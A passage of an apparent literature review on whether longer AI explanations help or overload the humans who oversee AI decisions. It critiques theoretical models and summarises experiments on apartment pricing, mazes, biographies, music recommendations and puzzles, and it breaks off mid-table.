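An explanation does not help an ideal decision-maker, because it can only rearrange or leave out information already in the facts, X, and the AI's output, Ŷ. If the decision-maker sees everything the AI sees, the AI's output does not help either. Anyone who expects explanations to help therefore assumes that real people do not get everything they could out of the facts.

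The benefit of any explanation is therefore at most R(X) minus the best payoff without any information about the case. Suppose 70% of applicants would repay. A bank that approves everyone without reading their files is right 70% of the time. If perfect use of the files would raise this to 88%, better judgement of individual cases can add at most 18 percentage points, with or without explanations. If the loan officer is already right 85% of the time, explanations of the file can add at most 3 points. If the officer also knows something that is not in the file, perhaps from meeting the applicant, that knowledge is part of X too and raises the maximum.

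Guo and colleagues describe how explanations can help imperfect decision-makers. Some people have an imprecise understanding of the facts, and an explanation helps them if they can get the relevant information from it more easily than from the case file. Others understand the facts but choose badly because they lack time or concentration. They can compare the AI's reasons with their own understanding to decide how far to trust its answer. People who know nothing about the task cannot judge the reasons, so they benefit only from direct information, such as the probability that the AI is right.

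Guo and colleagues applied the framework to data from two earlier experiments. In one, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews and did poorly without help, which left a lot of room for improvement. Highlighting influential words raised accuracy by 10 percentage points, and showing similar reviews raised it by 8. In the other, people judged whether reviews were positive or negative. The explanations added almost no useful information beyond what people's own judgements already reflected, and their effects on accuracy ranged from −2 to +1 percentage points. Guo and colleagues say their method would have predicted this failure.

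With the fake reviews, highlighting words at random raised people's accuracy by 7 points, even though random highlights carry no information about a review. People may have read more carefully, or they may have followed the AI more often, which would have helped because, according to Fok and Weld, the AI was much better at the task than they were.

Guo and colleagues also reject the claim that an explanation must be verifiable to help. A general statement about a model's accuracy does not let anyone check a particular answer, but if it shows that the model is unreliable, people may make better use of their own knowledge. This is a good argument against judging AI support by verifiability alone, but a weaker one against Fok and Weld's claim about explanations, because an accuracy figure is not an explanation.

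The theory is of little help in understanding overload. An ideal decision-maker can ignore useless information without effort, so the twenty reasons would never do harm. The ceiling is also the same for every explanation of a given case, so it can show when explanations are pointless but not which one to choose. Guo and colleagues compare explanations by the value each would have on its own, but warn that this ranking may not match how well they work in practice.

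One test varied the amount of information given to a language model that stood in for human overseers. The model judged whether another model had been trained on toxic comments, using one to five patterns found inside that other model. Three patterns contained almost all the useful information, but the accuracy gain still rose from 2 points with three patterns to 4 with five. Redundant information can apparently help a reader who has not fully used the earlier information. A person with limited working memory might respond differently.

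### Working memory and format

Cognitive load theory, which the psychologist John Sweller developed in the 1980s to explain why some teaching methods fail, starts from the limits of working memory. A common estimate, from the psychologist Nelson Cowan, is that people can hold about four items in mind at once. Sweller and his colleagues distinguish the load of the task itself, which depends on how many things a person has to consider together, from extraneous load, which comes from how the material is presented. Performance suffers when the two together exceed the person's capacity.

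For the loan officer, weighing the debt ratio against the payment history is part of the task. Finding the missed payments in ninth place, working out whether a weight of 0.22 is large, and keeping it in mind while opening the credit file are extraneous work. An explanation that puts the missed payments next to the relevant page of the file would remove most of this work. The theory predicts that cutting useless material helps most when the task is already demanding. Expertise also matters, since an experienced officer may recognise a familiar pattern in several entries and hold it in mind as a single item. Guidance that helps beginners can slow experts down, because they have to reconcile it with what they already know.

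The theory was designed for learners, who are supposed to work through all the material. An overseer can skip a long explanation, in which case it may cause no extra load but also do no good. It is also hard to estimate how much load an explanation will cause before people have used it, and so to predict at what point performance will drop.

Studies of AI explanations give the theory only partial support. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) reports that the size and structure of explanations affected cognitive load, but that load was less strongly linked to other properties than expected. Only one of the reviewed studies examined whether load affects how useful people find an explanation. *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025) reports that some researchers argue any explanation can reduce effort, while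 others found no significant difference from an AI without explanations. Concise explanations focused on relevant information seemed most likely to reduce load.

The type of explanation may matter as much as the amount. In *Impact of Explainable AI on Cognitive Load*, Herm (2023) gave 271 prospective physicians different types of explanation for a COVID-19 task. The type strongly affected their cognitive load, performance and task time, and local explanations gave the best balance of performance and effort.

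Cognitive fit theory offers a reason why format matters. Iris Vessey, an information systems researcher, proposed it in 1991 to explain why people did better with graphs in some experiments and with tables in others. She argued that people do best when the format emphasises the kind of information the task requires. Tables suit tasks that need exact values, and graphs suit those that need comparisons or trends. When the format does not match the task, people have to translate the information themselves, which takes effort and introduces mistakes.

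A loan officer checking whether a debt ratio exceeds 45% needs the number, while a chart would better show whether an applicant's missed payments are becoming more frequent. Vasconcelos and colleagues showed some people an AI's route through a maze as a line on the maze, and others the same route as a list of directions such as "left, up, right". The list clearly fitted the task poorly, because readers had to trace the route onto the maze themselves. The theory is harder to apply when a job mixes several tasks. Checking a loan application involves looking up exact figures, noticing patterns and reading documents, so no single format will fit all of it, and researchers can easily decide afterwards that the format with the better results was the one that fitted.

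### A model of declining control

Margondai and Mouloua (2026), in *The Transparency Paradox in Explainable AI*, propose a mathematical model of how explanations wear people down over time. They suggest that an explanation makes people question their own judgement, for example by showing that the AI used a factor they had missed. This self-questioning uses up working memory and weakens their sense of control over the decision, until they stop using the AI.

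Let A be a person's sense of control, which starts at 1, and let I be the level of information in the explanations, from 0 to 5. Then

dA = μ(I)A dt + σA dW, with μ(I) = μ0 − βI − γI².

Here μ(I) is the rate at which A grows on average. Without explanations it equals μ0, which is positive because the model assumes that people's motivation restores their sense of control. Each unit of information reduces the rate, and the γ term makes later units do more damage than earlier ones. The dW term adds random ups and downs in attention, and σ sets their size. Average control changes over time as A0·exp(μ(I)t), where A0 is the starting level, so it declines if μ(I) is negative. Setting μ(I) to zero and solving for I gives the level at which the decline begins:

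I* = (−β + √(β² + 4γμ0)) / 2γ.

With μ0 = 0.10 and β = γ = 0.05, the square root is √0.0225 = 0.15, and I* = (−0.05 + 0.15)/0.10 = 1. Margondai and Mouloua use a smaller γ of 0.01, which gives I* = 1.53.

A person disengages when A falls to a boundary B, which is lower for people with more working memory. For someone who can hold four items, B is 0.5. If μ(I) is below σ²/2, the average time until this happens is

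ln(A0/B) / (σ²/2 − μ(I)).

At I = 4 and σ = 0.20, μ is −0.26 and this person would give up after ln 2/0.28, or about 2.5 time units. Margondai and Mouloua equate one unit with ten minutes, so that is about 25 minutes.

They also calculate when a system should provide information. The information level follows dI = α(u)dt + σI dWI, where u is the rate at which the system supplies explanations, α(u) is how fast the person takes them in, and the last term is random variation. At each moment, the system scores

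Q(I) − κ(A0 − A)² − cu,

where Q(I) is decision quality, the middle term is a penalty for lost control and cu is the cost of supplying information. Quality follows Q(I) = Qmax·I·exp(−βQ·I²), which rises and then falls. The best policy turns out to be all or nothing. The system should explain at the maximum rate while the value of more information exceeds its cost, and otherwise stop. In their simulations, this policy achieved an average quality of 7.8, against 6.4 for constant explanation and 4.1 for none. The shares of users who disengaged were 47%, 96% and 10%.

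Most of these conclusions follow from what Margondai and Mouloua put into the model. They chose one formula in which information reduces control and another in which quality rises and then falls, so finding both patterns in the output is no evidence that people behave this way. The quality formula also gives a score of zero at I = 0, which would mean that people make worthless decisions without explanations, yet the loan officer got 780 out of 1,000 right without them. The support comes from simulations of the same equations, with 5,000 runs per condition, which can confirm the algebra but not that people's sense of control follows these equations. Margondai and Mouloua acknowledge that the model needs testing on people and say that an experiment is under way.

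Margondai and Mouloua describe disengagement as almost certain once the growth rate μ is "sufficiently negative", but their condition is μ < σ²/2, which a small positive growth rate can also meet. With σ = 0.20, σ²/2 is 0.02, so people whose control grows by an average of 1% per time unit will all disengage eventually. If β = γ = 0.05, this applies at any information level above about 0.86, although average control does not start to decline until I = 1. With their own values, the two levels are about 1.27 and 1.53. Between these levels, a few people whose control grows very large pull the average up, while random dips eventually take everyone to the boundary. This can take a long time: at I = 0.9 in the first example, the average time to disengagement is about 126 time units, or 21 hours. I* is therefore not a safe limit in the model, though the difference hardly matters for a single working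 session.

Some of the published figures do not match the equations. With the stated values, including Qmax = 10 and βQ = 0.04, the formulas give quite different results from those that Margondai and Mouloua report for control after 10 time units and for decision quality:

| Information level | Control, reported | Control, from the formula | Quality, reported | Quality, from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
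| 0 | 1.27 | 2.72 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 1 | 1.09 | 1.49 | 6.7 | 9.6 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.67 | 8.4 | 17.0 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.25 | 7.2 | 20.9 |
| 4 | 0.45 | 0.07 | 4.8 | 21.1 |
| 5 | 0.28 | 0.02 | 2.3 | 18.4 |

The reported quality peaks at level 2, and Margondai and Mouloua conclude that moderate explanation is best. But the formula peaks at 1/√0.08, or about 3.5, and falls only slightly by level 5. Their rule for when to stop explaining is also inconsistent. They recommend giving less information to people with a low sense of control, but the threshold they report, about 3.2 − 1.5A, is higher for those people.

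The studies they cite do not provide evidence for an inverted U either. They credit Buçinca and colleagues with showing that too much transparency overwhelmed people, but that experiment could not have traced such a curve because it did not increase the amount of explanation in steps. Its six conditions mainly varied whether and when the 199 participants saw the AI's suggestion and explanation, for instance at once, on request or after a 30-second wait. One condition added a confidence figure.

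Margondai and Mouloua also cite Wanner, Herm and colleagues (2021), in *Stop Ordering Machine Learning Algorithms by Their Explainability!*, for the finding that physicians did much better with local explanations than with global ones. Its abstract describes a different study, which compared the performance of five machine learning algorithms with how explainable users found them. A later paper with a similar title, by Herm, Heinrich and colleagues (2022), also measured how good people thought the explanations were. Margondai and Mouloua's description comes closer to Herm's experiment with prospective physicians, but that experiment compared types of explanation, not increasing amounts.

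The idea that explanations become more tiring over a long session may still be right. Few other theories address it, and it matters for overseers who review cases all day. It is still a hypothesis, though, and designers should not rely on the model's specific numbers.

### Where the theories disagree

The theories often agree that a short, relevant explanation is better than a long, confusing one, so an experiment that compares only those two cannot separate them. Other comparisons can:

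| Theory | Harder task, same explanation | Longer explanation | Higher reward for accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost-benefit model | Overreliance falls more, if checking stays cheap | People check less, and trust blindly or work alone | Overreliance falls |
| Verifiability | Helps only if people can still check the answer quickly | Helps only if the added material makes the answer easier to check | Little effect if people cannot check the answer |
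| Value of information | Helps more if people now miss more of what the facts show | Harmless to an ideal user; can help others use what they missed | Same ceiling on accuracy, but people may get closer to it |
| Cognitive load | Helps if it takes over part of the work, and otherwise does more harm | Decisions get worse once the load exceeds working memory | Little effect beyond that limit |
| Margondai and Mouloua's model | No prediction, as the equations omit difficulty | Quality rises and then falls, and people disengage sooner | No prediction, as the equations omit users' rewards |

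Offering rewards is a good way to test whether people are unwilling or unable to use a long explanation. If better pay leads the loan officer to find the error among the twenty reasons, checking had not seemed worth the effort. If the officer tries harder and still misses it, the more likely cause is limited working memory or an explanation that lacks what the officer needs to check the answer. Changing only the format tests cognitive fit, because the information and its maximum possible value stay the same.

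The theories also differ on what people do when an explanation overwhelms them. In the cost-benefit model, an officer who finds checking too much effort will accept the system's score if working alone would take even more effort, so overreliance rises. In Margondai and Mouloua's model, the officer stops using the system and decides alone, so underreliance rises and the officer may catch more of the system's errors. Average accuracy could fall by the same amount in both cases, so an experiment has to measure overreliance and underreliance separately and last long enough for people to get tired.

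## Experiments that vary how much is explained

Few experiments vary how much an explanation contains while keeping the AI's advice the same, and some of these collect only people's opinions of the explanation. The findings depend on whether researchers measure time, opinions, understanding or decisions.

### Pricing apartments with a visible or hidden model

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021) report the largest of these tests, a series of four experiments with 3,800 people. They preregistered the experiments, recording their hypotheses before collecting data. They recruited members of the public through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, and asked them to estimate the prices of New York apartments with help from a statistical model.

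Everyone saw the same eight features of each apartment, including floor area, number of bedrooms and distance from the subway. Some people had a model that used only two features, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, while others had a model that used all eight. Half of each group could see their model's coefficients, and the other half could not. Coefficients are the amounts a model adds to the price for each feature. The two-feature model added $350,000 per bathroom and $1,000 per square foot. Visible coefficients are a global explanation because they are the same for every apartment, but here they stayed on the screen during each decision.

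The researchers built the two models to give the same rounded price for every ordinary apartment in the test, so any difference in behaviour had to come from how they presented the model.

In the first experiment, 1,250 people practised on ten apartments and then priced twelve new ones. For each new apartment, four groups guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then gave their own price. A fifth group worked without a model. The last two apartments had odd layouts, and one of them had three bathrooms and one bedroom in 726 square feet. The model overpriced that apartment because it added the full $350,000 for each bathroom.

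| Model | Average error in guessing the model's prediction | Average error in own price, ordinary apartments | Average own price, three-bathroom apartment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two features, visible | $132,000 | $233,000 | $1.48 million |
| Eight features, visible | $261,000 | $248,000 | $1.38 million |
| Two features, hidden | $206,000 | $232,000 | $1.36 million |
| Eight features, hidden | $239,000 | $234,000 | $1.25 million |

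As the researchers expected, people predicted the two-feature model's prices much better when they saw its coefficients. The researchers also expected people to follow this model more closely than the hidden eight-feature model on ordinary apartments, but they found no significant difference. Every model helped people greatly on these apartments, since people without one were off by $331,000 on average. People with a model would have been more accurate still if they had accepted its price.

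The researchers had invented the three-bathroom apartment, so it had no true price, but they were confident that the model's price was too high. People who saw the model's coefficients stayed closer to that price than people who did not, and their own prices averaged about $125,000 more. The researchers had expected visible coefficients to help people spot the mistake.

The other odd apartment, with one bedroom and two bathrooms, was real. People who saw coefficients made larger errors on it than people who did not, and people without any model made the smallest errors. The researchers describe this comparison as post hoc, meaning they had not specified it as a hypothesis in advance.

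The second experiment repeated the first with 750 new people and prices divided by ten, in case unfamiliar New York prices had caused the result. This time the researchers predicted that visible coefficients would make people worse at correcting the model's mistakes. As in the first experiment, people who saw the coefficients were worse at correcting the model's mistake on the three-bathroom apartment.

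### Whether overload was the cause

In the third experiment, 999 people priced all twelve apartments before they learned anything about the model. They then saw the model and revised their prices. Showing the coefficients no longer detectably affected how well people corrected the model on the odd apartments. In the 2018 version of the paper, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues add that people who saw the coefficients corrected these mistakes better than those who saw them in the first two experiments. This is weaker evidence because it compares separate experiments, not randomly assigned groups.

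The researchers suggested information overload as one reason for the change. The details of the model may have kept people from noticing the strange layout, while people who had already priced the apartment on their own had probably looked at it more carefully. The researchers used "overload" to mean that the information on the screen competed for visual attention, not that it exceeded working memory.

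The other was anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number one has just seen. In the first two experiments, people set their final price while looking at their own guess of the model's prediction. Those who saw the two-feature model's coefficients could guess its inflated price fairly well, so they started from a number that was too high. Those who saw no coefficients apparently assumed, mistakenly, that the model would allow for the odd layout, so they started from a lower and better number. In the third experiment, people looked at their own earlier price instead.

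The fourth experiment, with 800 people, removed the guessing step and used only the two-feature model. For two apartments with odd layouts, half of the participants also saw a warning that the combination of bedrooms and bathrooms was unusual and that they should take it into account. Their average prices were:

| Apartment | Coefficients visible | Coefficients hidden | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 726 square feet, no warning | $1.43 million | $1.32 million | $110,000 |
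| 726 square feet, warning | $1.27 million | $1.27 million | None |
| 350 square feet, no warning | $1.03 million | $0.92 million | $110,000 |
| 350 square feet, warning | $0.89 million | $0.84 million | $50,000 |

Without the warning, people who saw coefficients again corrected less, even though nobody had guessed the model's prediction this time. For the 726-square-foot apartment, the gap was about as large as the $120,000 gap between the equivalent groups in the first experiment, so anchoring on guesses cannot explain much of that earlier gap. With the warning, the gap disappeared for one apartment and was no longer statistically significant for the other. This suggests that people who saw coefficients could correct the price once somebody pointed out the problem.

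The results fit the idea that people overlooked the layout, but the cause may have been distraction rather than overload. If the amount of information were the problem, eight coefficients should have done more harm than two. Yet in both of the first two experiments, people who saw two coefficients corrected the prediction for the three-bathroom apartment least. Two coefficients are also not much to read, but they may have drawn attention to bathrooms and floor area and away from the single bedroom.

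The coefficients may also have made the price seem justified. Someone who sees that each bathroom adds $350,000 may conclude that an apartment with three should be expensive. The warning would have weakened this reasoning too, because it told people that the layout mattered. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues did not track people's eyes or ask them to think aloud, so their data cannot separate these possibilities.

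Their evidence that the amount itself matters comes from further post hoc analyses of the first two experiments. People who saw all eight coefficients were the worst at guessing the model's predictions, followed the model least on ordinary apartments and made the largest errors there. But the differences in error were small, at most about 1% of the average price in the first experiment and 3% in the second. The eight-feature model also lowered its predicted price for each additional room, which was statistically correct but may have looked like a mistake. People may have trusted it less because of this apparent mistake, not because there was too much to read.

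The harm to error correction is much better established than its cause, since it appeared in three of the four experiments. Whatever the cause, a warning about the unusual input helped people more than seeing how the model worked, and it also helped those who could not see the coefficients. For the loan officer, the equivalent would be an alert that the name on the credit file does not quite match the name on the application. Such alerts require detecting unusual cases, and the researchers suggest training a second model to do this. Experienced officers might also spot more oddities unaided than members of the public did in one short session.

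### Longer rules and new concepts

The length of an explanation doesn't fully determine how hard it is to understand, because some items take much more effort than others. In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) measured which kinds of complexity slow people down. They wrote sets of if-then rules that supposedly came from an AI that recommended meals or medicines to aliens. They chose aliens so that participants couldn't rely on what they already knew.

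Participants used the rules for three tasks: working out what the AI would recommend, checking whether a given recommendation followed from the rules, and deciding whether changing one fact would change the answer. The researchers varied the number of rules, the length of each rule, how often the same conditions appeared, and the number of new concepts. In lending, a new concept might be "strained budget", defined as a debt ratio above 45% or rent above 40% of income.

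Adding new concepts to an explanation slowed people down most. Each one added about six seconds, so going from one to five added more than twenty seconds. Each extra line added only about a second, so going from two lines to ten added eight or nine. Repeating conditions had no significant effect on time.

People also took longer when a concept had its own name and definition than when each rule spelled out the condition, by about 13 seconds for medicines and 8 for meals. This is surprising, since names make rules shorter and could let people hold several conditions in working memory as a single item. Lage and colleagues suggest that the separate definitions made the rules harder to scan. Their participants were also new to each concept, whereas a loan officer who used "strained budget" every day might save time.

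People rated the longer rules and those with more concepts as harder to use, but none of the variations had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018), which describes an earlier round of these experiments, reports a similar pattern. Lage and colleagues told participants to put accuracy first and speed second, and they believe people therefore took longer on harder rules instead of making more mistakes. An overseer with ninety seconds per case is less able to do that.

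The researchers analysed only 367 of the 900 people they recruited, mainly because the others failed the practice questions, so the sample also favoured people who could handle the task. Even perfect accuracy would have meant only that people applied the AI's rules correctly. They never had to decide whether the rules themselves were wrong, as the loan officer must when the missed payments belong to someone else.

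### Ratings of trust and understanding

Other experiments measure how the level of explanation affects people's trust in an AI and their understanding of it. In *Explanations that backfire*, Ferguson, Franklin and Lagnado (2022) gave 573 people no explanation, an opaque one, a simple one or a detailed one. The AI either decided which patients should be treated first or predicted which criminals would reoffend. Opaque explanations lowered trust and understanding. Simple explanations affected both more strongly than detailed ones did. The level of explanation did not affect how fair people thought the AI was, but they thought the AI that predicted reoffending was less fair than the one that prioritized patients.

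Ferguson and colleagues discuss these results in terms of information overload, and say in their subtitle that explainable AI can cause it. But their participants judged the explanations without using them to make decisions. Someone can also feel they understand a short explanation because it leaves out the difficult parts. The experiment is good evidence about what makes an explanation appealing, but it does not show whether readers of the detailed version would have caught more or fewer errors.

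Kizilcec (2016), in *How Much Information?*, found a similar preference for a middle level, but only among people who were disappointed. The 103 participants were taking an online course in which students graded each other's essays, and software adjusted the marks for harsh or lenient graders. One group saw only the final grade. Another also read how the software had adjusted it, and a third saw the individual marks and adjustments as well. They then rated the process on questions about trust, fairness, accuracy and understanding, which Kizilcec combined into a trust score from 0 to 6:

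| Information shown | Grade lower than expected | Grade about as expected |
|---|---|---|
| Final grade | 3.02 | 4.18 |
| Final grade and description of the method | 3.72 | 3.70 |
| Final grade, method and individual marks | 2.77 | 3.89 |

The column for disappointed students looks like the upside-down U that researchers associate with overload, but the third group received a different kind of information as well as more of it. Kizilcec suggests that the individual marks may have confused people or turned their attention back to the disappointing result. Seeing one generous mark among several harsh ones could upset even a student who understood the system. The groups were also small once divided by expectation. Most importantly, these students were in the position of the loan applicant receiving a decision, not the loan officer checking one.

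In a more recent experiment, by contrast, people preferred the more detailed explanation. Anik and Bunt (2026), in *Designing Effective Training Dataset Explanations*, showed 32 people either a summary or a detailed account of the data behind an AI system. The detailed version increased cognitive load, but it also increased trust, perceived fairness and perceived understanding. If the experiment had measured only load, the detailed version might have seemed too long.

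They also tested progressive disclosure, which reveals information in stages, much like the layered explanations that the British guidance recommends. It made people feel that they had learned more but did not effectively reduce their cognitive load. Anik's project page, *How Much Detail Should a Training Data Explanation Include?* (2026), however, says that the detailed, staged version imposed a load comparable to that of the summaries and led people to write the best critiques of the AI. Because the page contradicts the published abstract on both load and which version people preferred, its claim about the critiques needs support from other studies.

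### Fuller explanations and better understanding

The main evidence against keeping explanations short comes from a small study of music recommendations. *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?* (Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues, 2013) distinguishes two properties that people often group together as "detail". Soundness is how truthfully each part of an explanation describes the system, and completeness is how much of the system the explanation covers. Telling the loan officer two of the system's twenty actual reasons would be sound but incomplete. A simplified account of how the system handles every input would be more complete but less sound.

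The researchers built a working music recommender and gave 17 people up to eight songs each, along with explanations on paper. Some explanations showed samples of the complicated decision trees that the system actually used, while others showed a simplified tree with a single feature, such as loudness. The more complete explanations covered more of the similar listeners whose tastes the system had used, and included a diagram of the whole process. After each song, participants said why they thought the system had chosen it. The researchers scored each person's mental model, or internal picture of how the system works, using their counts of correct and incorrect statements and the answers to a final questionnaire.

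Three of the four highest scores came from people given the most sound and most complete explanations, while most people given the medium version scored among the lowest. The researchers had expected the fullest explanations to overwhelm people and the medium version to work best. People given sound but incomplete explanations also did badly. They had to make sense of the real decision trees without the diagram that showed where the trees fitted in. Here, adding information seems to have made the difficult part easier to understand.

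Simplification also caused problems. People with the complete but simplified version thought the explanations were well worth the effort, but trusted them least. One participant could not understand why the system kept mentioning only loudness. The most detailed sheets drew attention away from the others. People with the real decision trees looked at the process diagram about half as often as those with the simplified trees, and they expressed uncertainty or asked for more information about twice as often.

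With only four or five people per version, the ranking could easily change in a larger study. The participants also had up to two hours for a handful of songs, and few overseers have that much time. Kulesza and colleagues measured understanding, which does not guarantee that people will catch errors. In the apartment experiments, the people who best predicted the model's behavior corrected its worst mistake least.

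The two studies are therefore compatible. A full account of how a system works may help when people have time to study it but distract them when it appears beside every case. The loan officer could learn how the scoring system works during training and then see only the facts worth checking for each application. No experiment described here tested that combination.

### More detail and more agreement

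Additional detail can also change decisions even when it isn't difficult to read. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) asked 240 people to judge used-car prices with an AI that combined photographs and technical specifications. One group saw only the AI's overall advice, while the other also saw its separate conclusions from the photographs and the specifications. Half of each group also received written explanations.

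The researchers expected the separate conclusions to be most useful when they conflicted, because a conflict would prompt people to look more closely, but people ignored conflicts. When the two conclusions agreed, people followed the overall advice more often, whether it was right or wrong. They treated agreement as evidence that the advice was right, although the researchers had selected the cars so that the advice was right 75% of the time whether or not the conclusions agreed.

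Written explanations did improve accuracy, but they too worked by making people follow the AI more, which helps when most of its advice is right. The extra conclusions also raised the researchers' measure of appropriate reliance, though this result fell just short of statistical significance.

In many real systems, advice is probably more reliable when different data sources agree, so trusting agreement would be less of a mistake than it was here. Mishra and colleagues nevertheless recommend showing the separate conclusions only when they conflict, and telling people what a conflict means for the system's reliability. People would then see less information in most cases, with the extra detail kept for those that deserve attention.

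Two extra conclusions about a car are unlikely to exceed anyone's working memory. So when people correct fewer errors after seeing more detail, researchers cannot assume overload, because the detail may have convinced those people that the AI was right.

### Slower work, worse ratings and worse decisions

A longer explanation can slow work, lower ratings or worsen decisions, and it can cause any of these without the others. Researchers and designers often use "overload" for any bad result of a longer explanation, which hides these differences.

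An organisation can calculate how much explanations slow work. Suppose an explanation takes the loan officer an extra 20 seconds to read. Over 30 applications, that adds ten minutes a day, which may be worthwhile if it helps the officer catch another person's missed payments. But if the officer has only 90 seconds per application, reading the explanation takes more than a fifth of that time. The officer then has to fall behind or skip something, and skipping the credit file could lead to a wrong decision.

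Worse ratings matter because people may stop reading explanations they dislike, even useful ones. Ratings can also conflict. For example, Anik and Bunt's participants found the detailed version more demanding but still preferred it.

Information overload occurs only when people make worse decisions because they have too much to process. To show this, an experiment would have to increase the amount of explanation in several steps and include AI errors for people to catch at each step. Lage and colleagues increased the amount in steps but did not ask people to catch the AI's errors. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested whether people corrected the AI's errors but compared only two amounts. This gap in the evidence matters for clinicians who see graded explanations in breast cancer diagnosis and for people who review the long traces of AI agents.

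Varying the reading time as well would help to identify why people miss errors. If they cannot finish reading the explanation, they should catch more errors with more time. Extra time may make little difference if the explanation has persuaded them that the AI is right.

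## Experiments that vary the task

An explanation that helps people with one decision may not help them with another, even if its length and format stay the same. To find out why, researchers have varied how difficult the task is, whether it involves pictures or words, the consequences of a mistake and how much time people have.

### Finding a way through a maze

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their cost-benefit model in five studies with 731 people in total. In this model, people weigh the effort of checking against the harm of a mistake. Participants picked the correct exit of a maze from four options. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people managed alone in pilot tests. Some participants also saw the AI's path drawn on the maze. When the suggestion was wrong, this path went through a wall.

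The first study, with 340 people, used easy, medium and hard mazes of 10 by 10, 25 by 25 and 50 by 50 cells. Among people who saw only the AI's suggestion, overreliance was higher in medium mazes than in easy ones. Adding a drawn path made no detectable difference in either, but it reduced overreliance and improved accuracy in the hard mazes, where it saves far more searching than in the easy ones.

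Two further studies changed the explanation. In one, the AI gave its path as a written list of steps, which did not reduce overreliance compared with no explanation, whatever the size of the maze. In the other, the explanation coloured the path blue from the point where it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw it accepted a wrong suggestion. Few real systems could offer such an explanation, because a system that detected its own mistakes so reliably could usually avoid them. In the last study, 76 people put a higher monetary value on explanations in harder mazes and on explanations that were easier to understand, as the model predicts.

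Even the ordinary path was unusually helpful, because it showed a valid route whenever the AI was right and a visible mistake whenever the AI was wrong. Anyone who followed it to the end could tell whether the AI was right. The loan officer's list of reasons may not show this.

### Cases with more than one plausible answer

Zhang, Buchner and colleagues (2024) found almost the reverse in *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer*. Two hundred participants read short biographies and decided whether each one described a teacher, professor, physician, surgeon or psychologist. Everyone saw an AI's answer, and about half also saw highlights on the words that counted most for and against that answer. The AI was right on roughly three quarters of the biographies, but the analysis covered only 14 on which it was wrong.

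The researchers measured difficulty by how much people disagreed when they had no AI. If a is the share who chose the most popular answer, the difficulty is

d = 1 − (a − 0.2) / 0.8,

where 0.2 is the lowest possible share with five options. The easiest biography scored 0.1, which means that 92% of people gave the same answer. The hardest scored 0.66, which means that only about 47% did.

On easy biographies, people who saw highlights agreed with the AI's wrong answers less often than people who did not. This advantage shrank as difficulty rose, and on the hardest biographies agreement was slightly higher with highlights. The change was statistically significant for agreement (p = .039) but not for accuracy (p = .118), so the evidence that highlights stop helping is stronger than the evidence that they do harm. Highlights could help on easy biographies because wrong advice misled some people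 even there. The researchers had expected no effect on these biographies because they assumed that people would rely on their own answer.

Separating two kinds of difficulty, as Zhang and colleagues suggest, largely resolves the conflict with the maze results. A large maze is hard because the search is long, but it has one right answer that anyone can confirm. A hard biography takes no longer to read than an easy one, but it fits more than one profession. Suppose a biography mentions both patients and lectures, and the AI answers "professor" and highlights "lectures". A reader who is already sure that the person is a physician can see that the AI gave too much weight to one word. A reader who is unsure learns only what the AI relied on, not which profession is correct. In the verifiability argument's terms, the drawn path let people check the answer itself, while the highlights helped only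 those who already had an answer to compare with the AI's.

Both kinds of difficulty occur in lending. The missed payments that belong to somebody else resemble the large maze, because the officer might take a long time to find them in the file but can quickly confirm the mix-up once an explanation points to them. An applicant with a good but irregular income is more like the hard biography. Experienced officers might disagree about this person even after reading the whole file, and knowing how much weight the system gave to income would not tell them who is right.

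This account still needs a direct test. The two experiments differed in their explanations as well as their tasks, and neither varied both kinds of difficulty while keeping the explanation the same.

Zhang, Ketenci Argin and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring the Effect of Mental Workload and Explanations on Appropriate AI Reliance*, studied difficulty by measuring brain activity. Thirty-four people wore electrode caps while they identified objects in blurred and distorted photographs. They had six seconds to choose among four options, then saw the AI's answer and chose again. In half of the trials, a heatmap also showed which areas of the photograph had influenced the AI's answer. The researchers calculated mental workload during the first choice from the ratio of two brain rhythms, one that strengthens with effort and one that weakens. An algorithm then sorted each person's decisions into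 low and high workload. In 79% of cases, this matched the researchers' own division of the pictures into easy and hard.

People switched to wrong advice far more often when their workload was high, but they were no more likely to switch to correct advice. The heatmaps had no significant effect at either level. At low workload, with or without a heatmap, people working with the AI did better than either did alone, but at high workload they did worse than the AI alone. The researchers point out that a heatmap often covers a sensible area even when the AI is wrong. If an AI mistakes a cat for a dog, for example, the heatmap may still highlight the animal. The electrodes recorded the effort of recognising the picture before any explanation appeared, so the experiment does not show that heatmaps overloaded anyone.

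### Visual puzzles and logic questions

Whether explanations help can depend as much on the material of a task as on its difficulty. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) reported in *The Persuasion Paradox* that written explanations hindered people on visual puzzles but helped them on logic questions. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* is a later version of the same work, with more data on the methods and more cautious conclusions.

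Each visual puzzle showed a three-by-three grid of patterns with one missing, and people chose the missing pattern from eight options. In the first experiment, students answered 37.0% of the puzzles correctly on their own. The AI's answer helped them, but the explanation that followed raised only their confidence. It also did not help them catch the AI's errors. When the AI was wrong and had disagreed with their first answer, they were right about 34% of the time both before and after seeing the explanation.

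Two larger experiments gave separate groups of 20 students different kinds of support. Everyone answered ten questions with an AI that was right on six. The main results were:

| Task and support | Right advice followed | AI errors corrected | Joint accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles, written explanation | 84.2% | 16.2% | 57.0% |
| Puzzles, probabilities | 75.8% | 37.5% | 60.5% |
| Logic, AI's answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
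| Logic, language model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| Logic, human experts' explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Logic, probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

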